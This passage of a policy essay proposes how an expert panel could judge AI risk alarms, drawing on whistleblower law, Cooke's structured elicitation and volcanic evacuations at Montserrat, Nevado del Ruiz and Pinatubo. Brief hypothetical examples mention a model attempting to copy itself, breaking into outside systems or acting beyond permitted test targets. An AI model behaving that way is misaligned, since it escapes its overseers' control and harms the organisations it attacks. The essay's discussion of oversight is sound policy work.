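In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October and said the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October.

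*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

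Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He saw talking to METR as his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also said communications about the dismissals might have made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

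These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share something outside that permission, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people it finds inconvenient. Outsiders can't judge between the accounts without knowing what the three shared, what OpenAI's arrangement with METR allowed, and how the company had treated other staff who did the same, none of which is public. Even if OpenAI was right, its remaining staff can't easily tell from its statement what they may say to an evaluator, so the cautious ones will say less.

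The case also shows a gap in the law. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, such as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also overrides contracts that would stop them from reporting. The protection covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over them or power to investigate. Neither Cal OES nor an evaluator such as METR is on that list. Older state law protects employees more widely, but mainly when they report a suspected breach of the law, so an engineer worried about a lawful training run may have no clear protection.

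In the European Union, whistleblower law covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. The law has a similar limit, because a danger need not involve a breach. Legal protection also tends to be slow. A court may award damages a year or two after an employee is dismissed, but by then the vetting body has lost its source inside the company.

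A better law would treat anything an employee tells the vetting body in good faith as authorised, whatever their contract says and even if they are mistaken. CEPEC already gives immunity to people who present predictions to it. The protection should not cover deliberate falsehoods, or handing over more than the claim requires, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). These limits would give companies some assurance that their secrets were safe and make clear to staff what they could disclose.

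Confidentiality matters as much as immunity, because a company can't easily punish someone it can't identify. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI body could similarly give a source's name to only two or three people, none of whom would judge the claim.

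Protecting a source's anonymity is hard in AI, where perhaps six people have seen a particular test result. Asking the company for that result would nearly identify the source. The body could instead ask for all tests of that type over three months, or make such requests routinely so that no single one attracts attention. The company should have a chance to answer the substance of a claim without learning who made it. Since members can't question an anonymous source properly, an anonymous report should be enough to justify a request for records but not a public warning.

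Staff also need to know when a worry is serious enough to report. Newhall and colleagues have a useful test for unlikely but very dangerous outcomes. Volcanologists should tell officials about such an outcome if they find it credible enough to watch for its early signs or to take some personal precaution. Similarly, if an AI company has quietly begun monitoring a model for attempts to copy itself, or moved it to more isolated computers, the body should hear about it, even though such a step does not prove that the danger is real.

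### Rules for hearings, reasons and minority opinions

A public hearing makes sense when a claimant has evidence that experts can examine and the question can wait a few days. The claimant should submit the method and data beforehand, and the body should publish them with the agenda, except for anything it must keep confidential. A claimant who refuses can still get a written answer. Browning's prediction would not have qualified for a hearing, because he never submitted it for scientific review. A claimant who qualifies could have half an hour, instead of CEPEC's three minutes, to present a case and take questions, and the company could reply in the same session.

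The body will sometimes have to close part of a hearing to protect a source, a trade secret or an unfixed security weakness. It should then publish the general reason and let any member who objects record the objection. Otherwise a company could keep most of its evidence private by calling it commercially sensitive, as Anthropic did with METR's report. In an emergency the body should talk to the people involved immediately and hold any public hearing afterwards.

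The body should give written reasons for every finding, even if they fill only a page. It should restate the claim in its most precise form, identify the weakest step in the argument, list the evidence it requested but did not receive, and say what would change its mind. NEPEC's report on Browning persuaded specialists because it rebutted his argument point by point. Written reasons also let outsiders correct the body's mistakes, as when an engineer points to the line of a log that it misread.

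Members who disagree should be able to publish their opinion in the same document, on the same day and in their own words. They should have to give a probability, name the fact on which they differ from the majority and propose a way to settle it. In the earlier example of a model that might black out part of a country within 90 days, an invented finding could read as follows:

| | Majority (seven members) | Minority (two members) |
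|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a blackout within 90 days** | 1% | 10% |
| **Point of disagreement** | The test network was easier to enter than a real one | The test network was about as secure as a real one |
| **What would settle it** | An inspection of two power companies' systems, which would take ten days | The same inspection |

An official reading this would know that the disagreement is about the security of power companies rather than the model, and could order the inspection that afternoon. If there had been a similar table for Guadeloupe, the volcanic glass might have gone to an independent laboratory in August.

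Publishing minority opinions has drawbacks. Journalists will often lead with the more frightening figure, and a minister can quote whichever opinion suits a decision already made. Members may also dissent to attract attention. Limiting each opinion to perhaps 500 words and requiring members to commit to a number that others can check later would discourage some of this. Keeping objections secret is usually worse, because a member may leak theirs, and the public will then learn of both the disagreement and the attempt to hide it.

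Outside experts should not have an automatic right to add their opinions, because every finding could then carry a statement from someone like Iben Browning, whose 1990 earthquake forecast seismologists rejected. Any voting member could attach an outsider's statement by explaining in writing why it deserves attention. A single persuaded member could then put an unpopular view in the official record, with that member's name on it.

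## How disagreeing experts reach one judgement

Officials who read a minority opinion learn that the experts disagree, but most will still ask the panel for a single probability. Suppose a panel of nine experts reports an average estimate of a 5% chance of disaster. All nine might think the chance is 5%, or five might think it is 1% and four might think it is 10%. The second case calls for a different response, because someone might be able to find out which group is right.

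Open discussion tends to hide such differences. Willy Aspinall, a risk specialist who worked on the eruption in Montserrat, thought a traditional hierarchical team there would probably have disregarded its junior scientists and local technicians. In *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2006), he also blamed self-promoting experts for dangerous advice in other eruptions. In a later article, quoted in Resources for the Future's *The Cooke Method* (2010), he warned that imposing agreement on scientists will "promote confusion between consensus and certainty".

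*Structured expert elicitation* is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' probabilities. The experts agree in advance on how to combine their answers, so they don't have to agree on the answer. Cooke and Goossens rank agreement on a single number as the hardest kind of consensus to reach.

### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, published the best-known version in 1991. It gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty.

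The organisers begin with *calibration questions* from the experts' own field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall in the four intervals these values create.

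The *calibration score* measures how closely the results match those percentages. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula. If *s* is the share of true answers that fell in an interval and *p* is the share expected there, the mismatch is:

*I* = sum over the four intervals of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

With *N* questions, the score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*NI*. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the result. In Aspinall's example, an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 questions. Three or four true answers outside those ranges would be no cause for alarm, but ten would be.

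An expert could avoid most misses by giving very wide ranges, so the *information score* is higher for narrower ones. For each question, the organisers find the span that covers every expert's values and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. They measure how much more concentrated the expert's answer is than an even spread across that span. If *r* is the fraction of the span that an interval takes up, the score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*) over the four intervals, averaged across the questions.

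Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The organisers can set the cut-off by trying different values, scoring the combined answer each one produces as if it came from another expert, and keeping the value that scores best. The panel's answer to the real question is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

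### An example with three experts

In this invented example, three experts answer ten calibration questions and then estimate the chance that a new AI model will break into an outside company's systems within a month of release. The scores follow from the formulas, assuming each expert's range sits in the middle of the span.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True answers in the four intervals** | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
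| **Part of the span that the 90% range covers** | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| **Calibration score** | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| **Information score** | 0.55 | 0.95 | 2.38 |
| **Product** | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.004 |
| **Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05** | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| **Estimated chance of a break-in** | 4% | 10% | 60% |

The combined estimate is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 10%, or 6.4%. A simple average would be about 25%, almost entirely because of C.

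C's ranges missed six of the ten true answers, when about one miss would be normal. That is a good reason to distrust C's confidence, but C may still have seen something the others haven't. A panel should ask what the 60% is based on before it drops its most alarmed member from the average.

Small samples also make the weights sensitive to a single answer. If one more true answer had fallen just inside B's range instead of above it, B's calibration score would have been 0.71, and A and B would have swapped weights. The combined estimate would have risen only to 7.6%, so it can stay fairly stable even when the ranking of the experts changes.

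Critics have long complained that the weights depend on the choice of questions, and Calleo adds that the formula assumes the questions are independent. If several questions depend on the same surprising event, that event can make a good expert look bad on all of them. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% when the questions were related. For three real studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

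### How Montserrat used the method

The Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in July 1995 on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean with about 12,000 residents. Aspinall and a colleague had already suggested using Cooke's method in volcanic crises, because of the public quarrel between scientists on Guadeloupe in 1976. Montserrat was the first place it was tried.

The organisers hurriedly wrote a small set of calibration questions in the first weeks. One asked what percentage of deaths *pyroclastic flows* cause worldwide. These fast avalanches of hot gas and ash were the main danger on the island. Another asked for the published cost of a well-known evacuation. The questions were meant to test the experts' judgement about hazards more than their scientific knowledge. More than 70 scientists and technical staff helped monitor the volcano over the next decade, and nearly all took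 part in elicitations.

At full strength, the method gave the highest-scoring person 48,000 times the weight of the lowest. Reducing the statistical power of the calibration test to a third, which treats every three questions as one, cut the ratio to 27 to 1. Aspinall admits that people often find the narrower spread easier to accept, and Calleo shows that the adjustment also partly corrects for related questions.

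In the first months of the Montserrat crisis, the experts estimated probabilities for an *event tree*, a diagram that branches from each possible development to those that might follow. Resources for the Future says that one group gave officials useful guidance, including the chance of a violent explosion, within two hours. Most studies that use Cooke's method take between one person-month and one person-year of work. The experts on Montserrat had to answer the calibration questions only once, which saved time in each emergency.

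A panel appointed by the British government made fuller risk assessments from December 1997 until 2003, when the Scientific Advisory Committee replaced it (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015, *Risk assessment case history*). The committee usually met every six months and estimated the chances of 10 to 30 scenarios, typically for the year ahead. A computer simulation combined these estimates with population data to estimate each resident's risk of being killed.

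The governor could order people to leave, in consultation with a committee of the local government. *Modelling risk and risking models* (Donovan and Oppenheimer, 2015) describes how the advice reached them. The island's volcano observatory gave the daily advice, and its head usually briefed officials after the scientific committee met. One senior scientist said these talks were fairly basic, along the lines of "do we have to leave or don't we?" The scientific committee also published a short summary and a full technical report within a few weeks.

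Officials gave the scientists no formal account of how they used the advice. Aspinall and Wadge could link few, if any, changes in the evacuation zones to specific recommendations, though most changes were consistent with the assessed risk. An AI panel should ask officials to respond in writing to each of its findings. Otherwise it can't tell whether they ignored a probability, misunderstood it or had good reasons to act differently.

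### How the forecasts compared with events

The committee checked 110 of its probabilities against what happened, using a measure based on the *Brier score*. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Of these forecasts, 75 concerned threats to life, and 83% of those 75 scored better than an "uninformed" baseline.

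Most expert panels do less checking than this, but the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the baseline. If "uninformed" meant even odds, any forecast below 50% would beat it whenever nothing happened. Beating a simple rule, such as expecting the next year to resemble the last, would be better evidence of skill. People involved in the forecasts also carried out the evaluation. Aspinall and Wadge report that no event had surprised the scientists or exceeded the size of their scenarios.

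Most of the forecasts that were checked were made after the worst day of the eruption, 25 June 1997, when pyroclastic flows killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. Scientists had by then been using elicitation for more than a year. Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Pyroclastic Flow Activity on 25 June 1997* says that a large event "was not a surprise" and that the flows largely matched its hazard map and warnings. But at 08:20 that morning, after a period of smaller flows, the police had been told they could reopen the checkpoints into Plymouth, the main town, for essential services. The police closed them again at about 12:30, and the deadly flows began at 12:55. The airport was still open, and staff evacuated it at about 13:00.

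Discover MNI's *Premier Meade Summarises Key Lessons Montserrat Learned from Lives Lost* (2025) reports that an inquest into 18 of the deaths found that the airport's continued operation contributed to them. Weighting the experts' judgements more accurately would not have closed the airport, because the scientists had identified the dangerous area and people were still living or working in it.

### What social scientists criticised

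Amy Donovan and Clive Oppenheimer, geographers at Cambridge, interviewed 62 residents, scientists and officials, and observed two of the committee's meetings. They noted that no social scientists had officially taken part in the risk assessments. Their absence mattered because the assessments depended on choices about people as well as about the volcano.

Their main example is from early 2007, when part of the volcano's lava dome collapsed towards an inhabited valley. Scientists used new computer models to estimate how far future flows might travel, and officials evacuated part of the area. Donovan and Oppenheimer attribute the rise in calculated risk to the improved models, not to a change in the volcano. The committee also acknowledged that an individual's risk depended heavily on where it drew the line between two zones, which determined who counted as living in the more dangerous one.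 An official who saw only the final number would not see that choice, however carefully the experts' estimates were averaged.

Some residents called the evacuations false because the flows had not destroyed their houses. Others were angry that a neighbour could stay while they had to leave. A local official recalled people objecting that "you only get out of your computer what you put in".

The criticism extended to the elicitation itself. In their *Reply to comment from W.P. Aspinall on "Social studies of volcanology"*, Donovan, Oppenheimer and Bravo accepted that Cooke's method makes advice more objective and accountable, but maintained that it remains subjective in several ways. A later survey supports them. For *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment* (2017), Donovan, Eiser and Sparks asked 70 scientists at volcano observatories about the likelihood of eruptions, using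 different wordings, and found that 71% gave answers that were inconsistent in some way. Scoring and weighting experts can't correct for differences in how they understood a question, so someone needs to test the wording first.

### Equal weights and the IDEA protocol

The simplest alternative is to give everyone the same weight. This needs no calibration questions, and nobody has to tell a famous professor that their opinion has zero weight. But one overconfident member can pull the average a long way, as C did in the example.

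Whether Cooke's weights do better is harder to establish than his supporters' early comparisons suggested. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that one of these comparisons judged the methods by Cooke's own score, on the same questions used to set the weights, which gave his method an unfair advantage. Researchers have since set the weights with some questions and tested them on others. Cooke's weights still usually did better, though by a smaller margin.

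Researchers in Australia developed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which experts discuss a question but don't have to agree on an answer. Each expert first studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts compare evidence and explain their reasoning. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the facilitator combines these second estimates, usually with equal weights.

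The discussion helps reveal when two experts have read a question differently, which Cooke's scores can't do. It can also spread a mistake if a persuasive member is wrong, so the facilitator should keep the estimates from both before and after the discussion. A large shift may mean that someone shared good evidence, or just that someone argued well.

A new AI panel would do best to start with IDEA and equal weights, because it would have no scores for its members. It could include calibration questions in its regular meetings and move to Cooke's weights once each member had answered about 20 reasonably independent ones. Whichever method it used, it should publish the range of individual estimates next to the average.

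### The dispute over AI risk probabilities

Some critics think that a panel should not give governments any probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but there are none for extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate it from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly can for asteroid strikes, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

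The best evidence on whether debate brings disagreeing experts together comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. The median forecaster with a strong record on other subjects put it at 0.38%.

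A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster is reliable about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never go below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. Exposing this flaw with common scoring rules would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, or even a trillion. Those figures assume that the questions are spread evenly across all probabilities, so very few concern rare events. A panel that asked only about rare events would need far fewer forecasts, perhaps 300 to cast doubt on a repeated 1%, as with the Bombay Beach swarms, but that is still more than it could collect quickly on catastrophes.

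Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government needs to justify costly restrictions to the people it restricts, and can't do so with a number that nobody can explain. This is a strong objection to basing a law on a 3% chance of extinction. It applies much less to a claim that a named model can break into a certain kind of network, or will do so within 90 days, because tests or events can soon prove it wrong. They accept that measuring forecasters' skill has been invaluable in geopolitics, where questions are often of this kind.

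The difficult claims are in between, such as the earlier 2% forecast of a blackout within 90 days. Ninety days without a blackout would barely test that forecast. A panel can make it easier to check by splitting it into steps, such as whether the model can get into the power company's systems, whether an attacker will try and whether the company would notice. The panel can observe the outcome of each step more often than the final disaster, so it can learn from the steps sooner.

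When even the steps are too uncertain, officials can prepare without relying on a probability. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose listing varied crises and asking which government abilities would help in most of them. Their pilot rated only 13 of 65 abilities, so its rankings are tentative. Officials can use the approach to guide preparations, but not to judge whether a particular alarm is credible.

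### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

The same tournament shows that short-term AI forecasts can be scored, and that they can score poorly. In July 2025, AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2022, the experienced forecasters had put the chance of this by 2025 at 2.3%, and the subject experts at 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute also checked predictions for three AI benchmarks. Across all four questions, the forecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

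Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the people with better general forecasting records were further off. Ryan Greenblatt made the same kind of error in 2026, when METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration far exceeded his prediction. But the four tournament questions illustrate Calleo's problem. They all depended on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so getting them wrong is closer to one error than to four independent ones.

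People who underestimate what models can do may not be underestimating the harm models will cause, which also depends on attackers, safeguards and luck. Their errors therefore do not show that the most worried experts are right about catastrophe. The institute found little relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that skill at one kind of question carries over to the other. A panel could use its members' scores to weight their judgements about next month's model, but should not use them to settle a dispute about extinction.

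### Six calibration questions for an AI panel

An AI panel could start scoring its members' estimates immediately, using questions like those below. Members would give a low, middle and high value for each question, and the staff would get the correct answers from people outside the panel.

| Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| **1. In how many of 200 new test runs will a named model try to act outside its permitted targets?** | A government testing institute runs the test that week in a sealed copy of the internet |
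| **2. What percentage of an unpublished set of hacking tasks can a named model complete?** | The institute runs the tasks after members have answered |
| **3. For the last 20 AI incidents in a regulator's files, what was the median number of days before the developer noticed?** | The regulator's confidential records |
| **4. How many malicious packages did a public software registry remove last month?** | The registry's records |
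| **5. What percentage of a country's power companies installed a particular security fix within 30 days?** | The national cyber security agency |
| **6. How many reports of critical safety incidents will California receive from AI developers in the next 30 days?** | Cal OES |

The first two questions test whether members understand current models. The others concern detection, ordinary attacks, defences and reporting, so one unexpectedly capable model would not make every answer wrong. Several also resemble steps in a real alarm claim. A member who already knows an answer, perhaps from working with the regulator, should skip that question.

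Six questions are enough for practice but not for setting weights. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss only about one answer in ten, but someone whose ranges missed two of the six, one on each side, would still get a calibration score of 0.49. If the panel asked six new questions at each quarterly meeting, it would have 24 within a year.

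## Who decides to act, and at what level of danger

An official who hears that an AI model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm still has to decide whether to restrict it. That decision depends on how much harm the restriction would prevent, what losses it would cause and who would bear them. Experts on AI models have no special knowledge of these things. Governments near active volcanoes face the same problem, and they usually have scientists estimate the risk and officials decide what to do.

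### Why scientists advise and officials decide

In the Philippines, mayors and provincial governors make most decisions about evacuation, sometimes on a national agency's recommendation, as Newhall (2021) explains in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't*. Voters can remove a governor, unlike a volcanologist, for emptying a town without good reason. A governor can also find out quickly whether there are enough buses and how many families would lose a harvest. Leaving the decision to officials also helps scientists estimate the probability of an eruption honestly, since they may understate it if they expect blame for a needless evacuation or overstate it if they fear blame for deaths.

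Scientists left to decide alone might also wait too long. According to *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009), exercises simulating eruptions near Naples and Auckland showed that some volcanologists call for an evacuation only when an eruption is reasonably likely. A 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow is weak evidence to a scientist, but someone living in the flow's path may find that risk intolerable.

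When time is short, the division of roles between scientists and officials can break down because each side waits for the other. Officials want certainty before they act, while scientists think it isn't their place to press for a decision. Raymundo Punongbayan, who directed the Philippine volcano institute (PHIVOLCS) during the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, avoided this problem by giving officials a simple picture and glossing over the uncertainties. This worked, but it brought him close to making the decision himself. Newhall, who worked on the crisis, thinks Punongbayan could have lost his job if the volcano hadn't erupted.

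AI adds a third party, because the company that runs a model is often the only one that can switch it off quickly. An official's order does little if nobody at the company is on duty to carry it out.

### The cost–loss rule

Suppose a protective measure costs *C* and would avoid a loss of *L* if the danger is real. Let *P* be the probability that it is real. Acting costs *C* every time. Not acting costs *P* × *L* on average, because the avoidable loss occurs only in that share of cases. Acting is cheaper when *C* is less than *P* × *L*, so officials should:

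act if *P* > *C*/*L*

In *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, Marzocchi and Woo (2007) applied this rule to Vesuvius, near Naples. They wanted governments to set the figures in quiet times, when people can examine them without the stress of an emergency.

In an invented example, evacuating a town of 10,000 people for a month costs €2,000 per person, or €20 million. If the volcano erupts, the evacuation saves 500 lives. The government is normally willing to spend €2 million to save a life, so the loss avoided is €1 billion and the threshold for evacuating is a 2% chance of an eruption. If scientists put the chance at 3%, the expected loss from staying is €30 million, and the government should order people out. But 97 out of 100 such evacuations would be false alarms, so a government that follows the rule correctly will usually look as if it overreacted.

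Marzocchi and Woo inferred the value of a life at Vesuvius from a scheme that offered families €30,000 to move out of the danger zone. That is about €8,600 per person to avoid a roughly 1% chance of dying in an eruption, which implies about €860,000 per life. They rounded this down to €800,000 and put the cost of a three-month evacuation at €8,000 per person. Assuming that evacuation would save one resident in ten if the volcano erupted, the threshold for evacuating is €8,000 divided by a tenth of €800,000, or a 10% probability of eruption.

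Other reasonable inputs give very different answers. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* calculates evacuation thresholds for Auckland's volcanic field from about 0.3% to 2%, depending on the value of a life and whether people leave for one month or three. These thresholds are for the chance of volcanic impact, whereas the Vesuvius figure is for the chance of an eruption, which might miss most residents. Officials need to know which event a threshold refers to before they compare it with a panel's probability.

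The rule works the same way for AI. Suppose that a popular model may be able to help attackers shut down hospital networks, and that an attack in the next two weeks would cause $2 billion of damage. After that, the hospitals will have fixed the weakness. Officials can choose one of three measures, with these invented figures:

| Measure, for two weeks | Cost | Loss avoided if an attack is coming | Chance of attack above which it beats the row above |
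|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra monitoring** | $0.5 million | $200 million | 0.25% (compared with doing nothing) |
| **Access for vetted users only** | $20 million | $1 billion | 2.4% |
| **Withdrawing the model** | $120 million | $1.6 billion | 17% |

Withdrawal is better than doing nothing if the chance of the damage is above 7.5%. But restricting access already provides most of the benefit. Going from restricted access to withdrawal costs another $100 million and avoids another $600 million of damage, so it is worthwhile only above about 17%. If the panel puts the chance at 5%, officials should restrict access and leave the model running. An official who considered only withdrawal would do nothing at 5%, even though the cheaper measure of restricting access was worth taking.

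### When the loss is extreme, the measure leaks or better evidence is coming

*L* is only the loss that the measure would prevent, which can be much smaller than the total loss. If half the people in the invented town were still stuck in traffic when the volcano erupted, the evacuation would save 250 lives instead of 500, and the threshold would double to 4%. Similarly, restricting an AI model may prevent only part of the loss, because attackers may switch to a rival's model or already have a copy. If attackers could easily get around a restriction, the government would need stronger evidence to justify it, or would need to get other developers to act at the same time.

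Extreme losses drastically lower the probability needed to justify acting. If the worst case would cost $10 trillion and withdrawal would avoid 80% of that loss, the $120 million measure would pass at a probability of about 1 in 67,000. No panel can reliably tell those odds from one in a million, so the decision would depend on a number nobody can check. Anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could use the rule to justify almost any measure. But ignoring such a danger would be reckless, because the rule averages over many decisions and a society may not survive a catastrophe to make the next one. A sensible compromise is for officials to take cheap, reversible precautions on weak evidence and hold back expensive ones until someone has confirmed at least part of the path to the disaster.

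A worse scenario doesn't always justify a bigger response. Some volcanologists wanted the plan for Vesuvius to cover an eruption as large as the one that buried Pompeii. Marzocchi and Woo estimated that even if an eruption were certain, the chance of one that large would be only about 10%. Evacuating the outer zone would be worthwhile only if it saved the lives of more than a tenth of its residents, which Marzocchi and Woo thought unlikely.

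Officials often want to wait for the next bulletin. Marzocchi and Woo compare the cost of a needless evacuation with the harm from starting late. Let *U* be the share of people who would still be in the danger zone when the eruption came, and let *O* be the odds that the next bulletin shows the threat falling rather than rising. Officials should evacuate now if:

*U* (if they wait) − *U* (if they start now) > *O* × *C*/*L*

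With the 10% threshold for Vesuvius and a threat equally likely to rise or fall, people should leave immediately if waiting would trap more than another 10% of them. If the threat is three times as likely to fall as to rise, the figure is 30%. The formula assumes that an eruption always follows a rising threat, so it favours leaving early.

For AI, the risk of waiting depends mostly on what can't be undone. A company can switch off a model on its own servers in minutes, so waiting a day for a decisive test may do little harm if no attack is under way. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Officials who doubt a model's safety should therefore be more willing to delay the publication of its weights than to interrupt a running service.

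### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Colombia had months of warning before its worst volcanic disaster. Climbers on Nevado del Ruiz began reporting earthquakes and plumes of gas in December 1984, and by 7 October 1985 the national geological institute, INGEOMINAS, had finished a preliminary hazard map. According to the National Research Council's *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, the map predicted that the town of Armero would be completely inundated, and the institute put the chance of catastrophic mudflows at 100% if the volcano erupted. Members of Colombia's Congress complained that the warnings might frighten people, but the council's researchers found no sign that they had.

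At about 3 p.m. on 13 November, the volcano threw out a column of ash. The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) reconstructs the following hours from accounts that differ in detail. INGEOMINAS's regional director recommended preparing to evacuate, and an emergency committee met from 5 to 7 p.m. At about 7:30 the Red Cross in the regional capital reportedly ordered an evacuation of Armero by radio, but the researchers found no reports of a systematic effort to warn residents.

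The main eruption began just after 9 p.m. and melted part of the summit ice. At about 9:45 the regional head of civil defence tried to order Armero to evacuate but could not get through. Mud reached the town sometime after 11 p.m. Local officials may have had up to an hour and three-quarters to sound a general alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. About 23,000 people died, an estimated 22,000 of them in Armero.

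Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, concludes that the government was "not willing to bear the economic or political costs of early evacuation". The government had accepted the catastrophe as a calculated risk, but the calculation looks poor under the cost–loss rule. Marzocchi and Woo value a life at 25 years of average output per person, and each day away from home at one day of that output. Assuming mud would kill three-quarters of the people who stayed in Armero, one night on the hills would be worthwhile if the chance of a mudflow that night was above about 1 in 7,000, and three months away would be worthwhile if the chance over those months was above about 1.3%. INGEOMINAS had pointed out that earthquakes like those at Ruiz accompany large eruptions about 25% of the time.

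The calculation makes the decision look easier than it was. The National Research Council doubted that people would have gone out into darkness and rain for a vaguely explained reason. The mayor of Armero reportedly thought the mud would move slowly, and was saying over his radio that he didn't see much danger when it swept him away. The authorities had planned a meeting to work out how local officials would pass on a warning and what residents should do, but it was set for 15 November, two days after the eruption.

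### Pinatubo, 1991

Mount Pinatubo had not erupted for about 500 years when steam explosions began on 2 April 1991. Scientists from PHIVOLCS and the USGS had no earlier monitoring data and thought they couldn't promise a specific prediction, so on 13 May they introduced a five-level alert scale, which Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues describe in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*. Civil defence officials and military commanders then tied their own plans to the levels.

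| Date | Alert level | Meaning | Recommended evacuation radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| **13 May** | 2 | Rising magma is probable and could eventually cause an eruption | 10 km |
| **5 June** | 3 | Eruption possible within two weeks | 10 km |
| **7 June** | 4 | Eruption possible within 24 hours | 20 km on the west side |
| **9 June** | 5 | Eruption in progress | 20 km on all sides |
| **14 June** | 5 | Same | 30 km |
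| **15 June** | 5 | Same | 40 km |

On 10 June, US commanders moved 14,500 people out of Clark Air Base. The mayor of a nearby city accused the Americans of overreacting. The main eruption came on 15 June and was one of the largest of the twentieth century. More than 60,000 people had left by then, and Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that over 20,000 of them would certainly have died had they stayed. They put the death toll at 200 to 300, while Newhall later put it at about 400. Most victims died when roofs collapsed under ash soaked by a typhoon, a danger the warnings had understated. In *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997), the USGS says the property saved was worth many times the cost of the forecasts and evacuations.

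The team raised the alert to Level 5 because observers mistook a cloud of ash for a pyroclastic flow. Some scientists thought the step premature, but it led more people to leave before the large explosions began on 12 June. Luck helped in other ways. Newhall thinks the magma could have stalled underground at any time until the end of May. USGS geologist Rick Hoblitt told Live Science (*Pinatubo*) that the pace of events was "just about right for people to react". One success doesn't prove that the scale would work in a faster or longer crisis.

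People misunderstood the wording from the start. Many read "eruption possible within 2 weeks" to mean that one would come, and one commander took Level 4 to mean that he had 24 hours to evacuate. The warnings also didn't reach everyone. *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, reports a survey of 234 people in which 29% had learned of the danger only by seeing the explosions of 12 June.

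The scale worked worst after the emergency. In July 1992 a lava dome began to grow in the crater, which technically counted as an eruption, so PHIVOLCS raised the alert to Level 5 and kept it there for months, although residents could see nothing happening. Punongbayan and colleagues think this "probably eroded" some of the trust they had earned. In December the institute rewrote the scale, reserving Level 5 for hazardous explosive eruptions and making the time windows vaguer.

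### Mammoth Lakes, 1982

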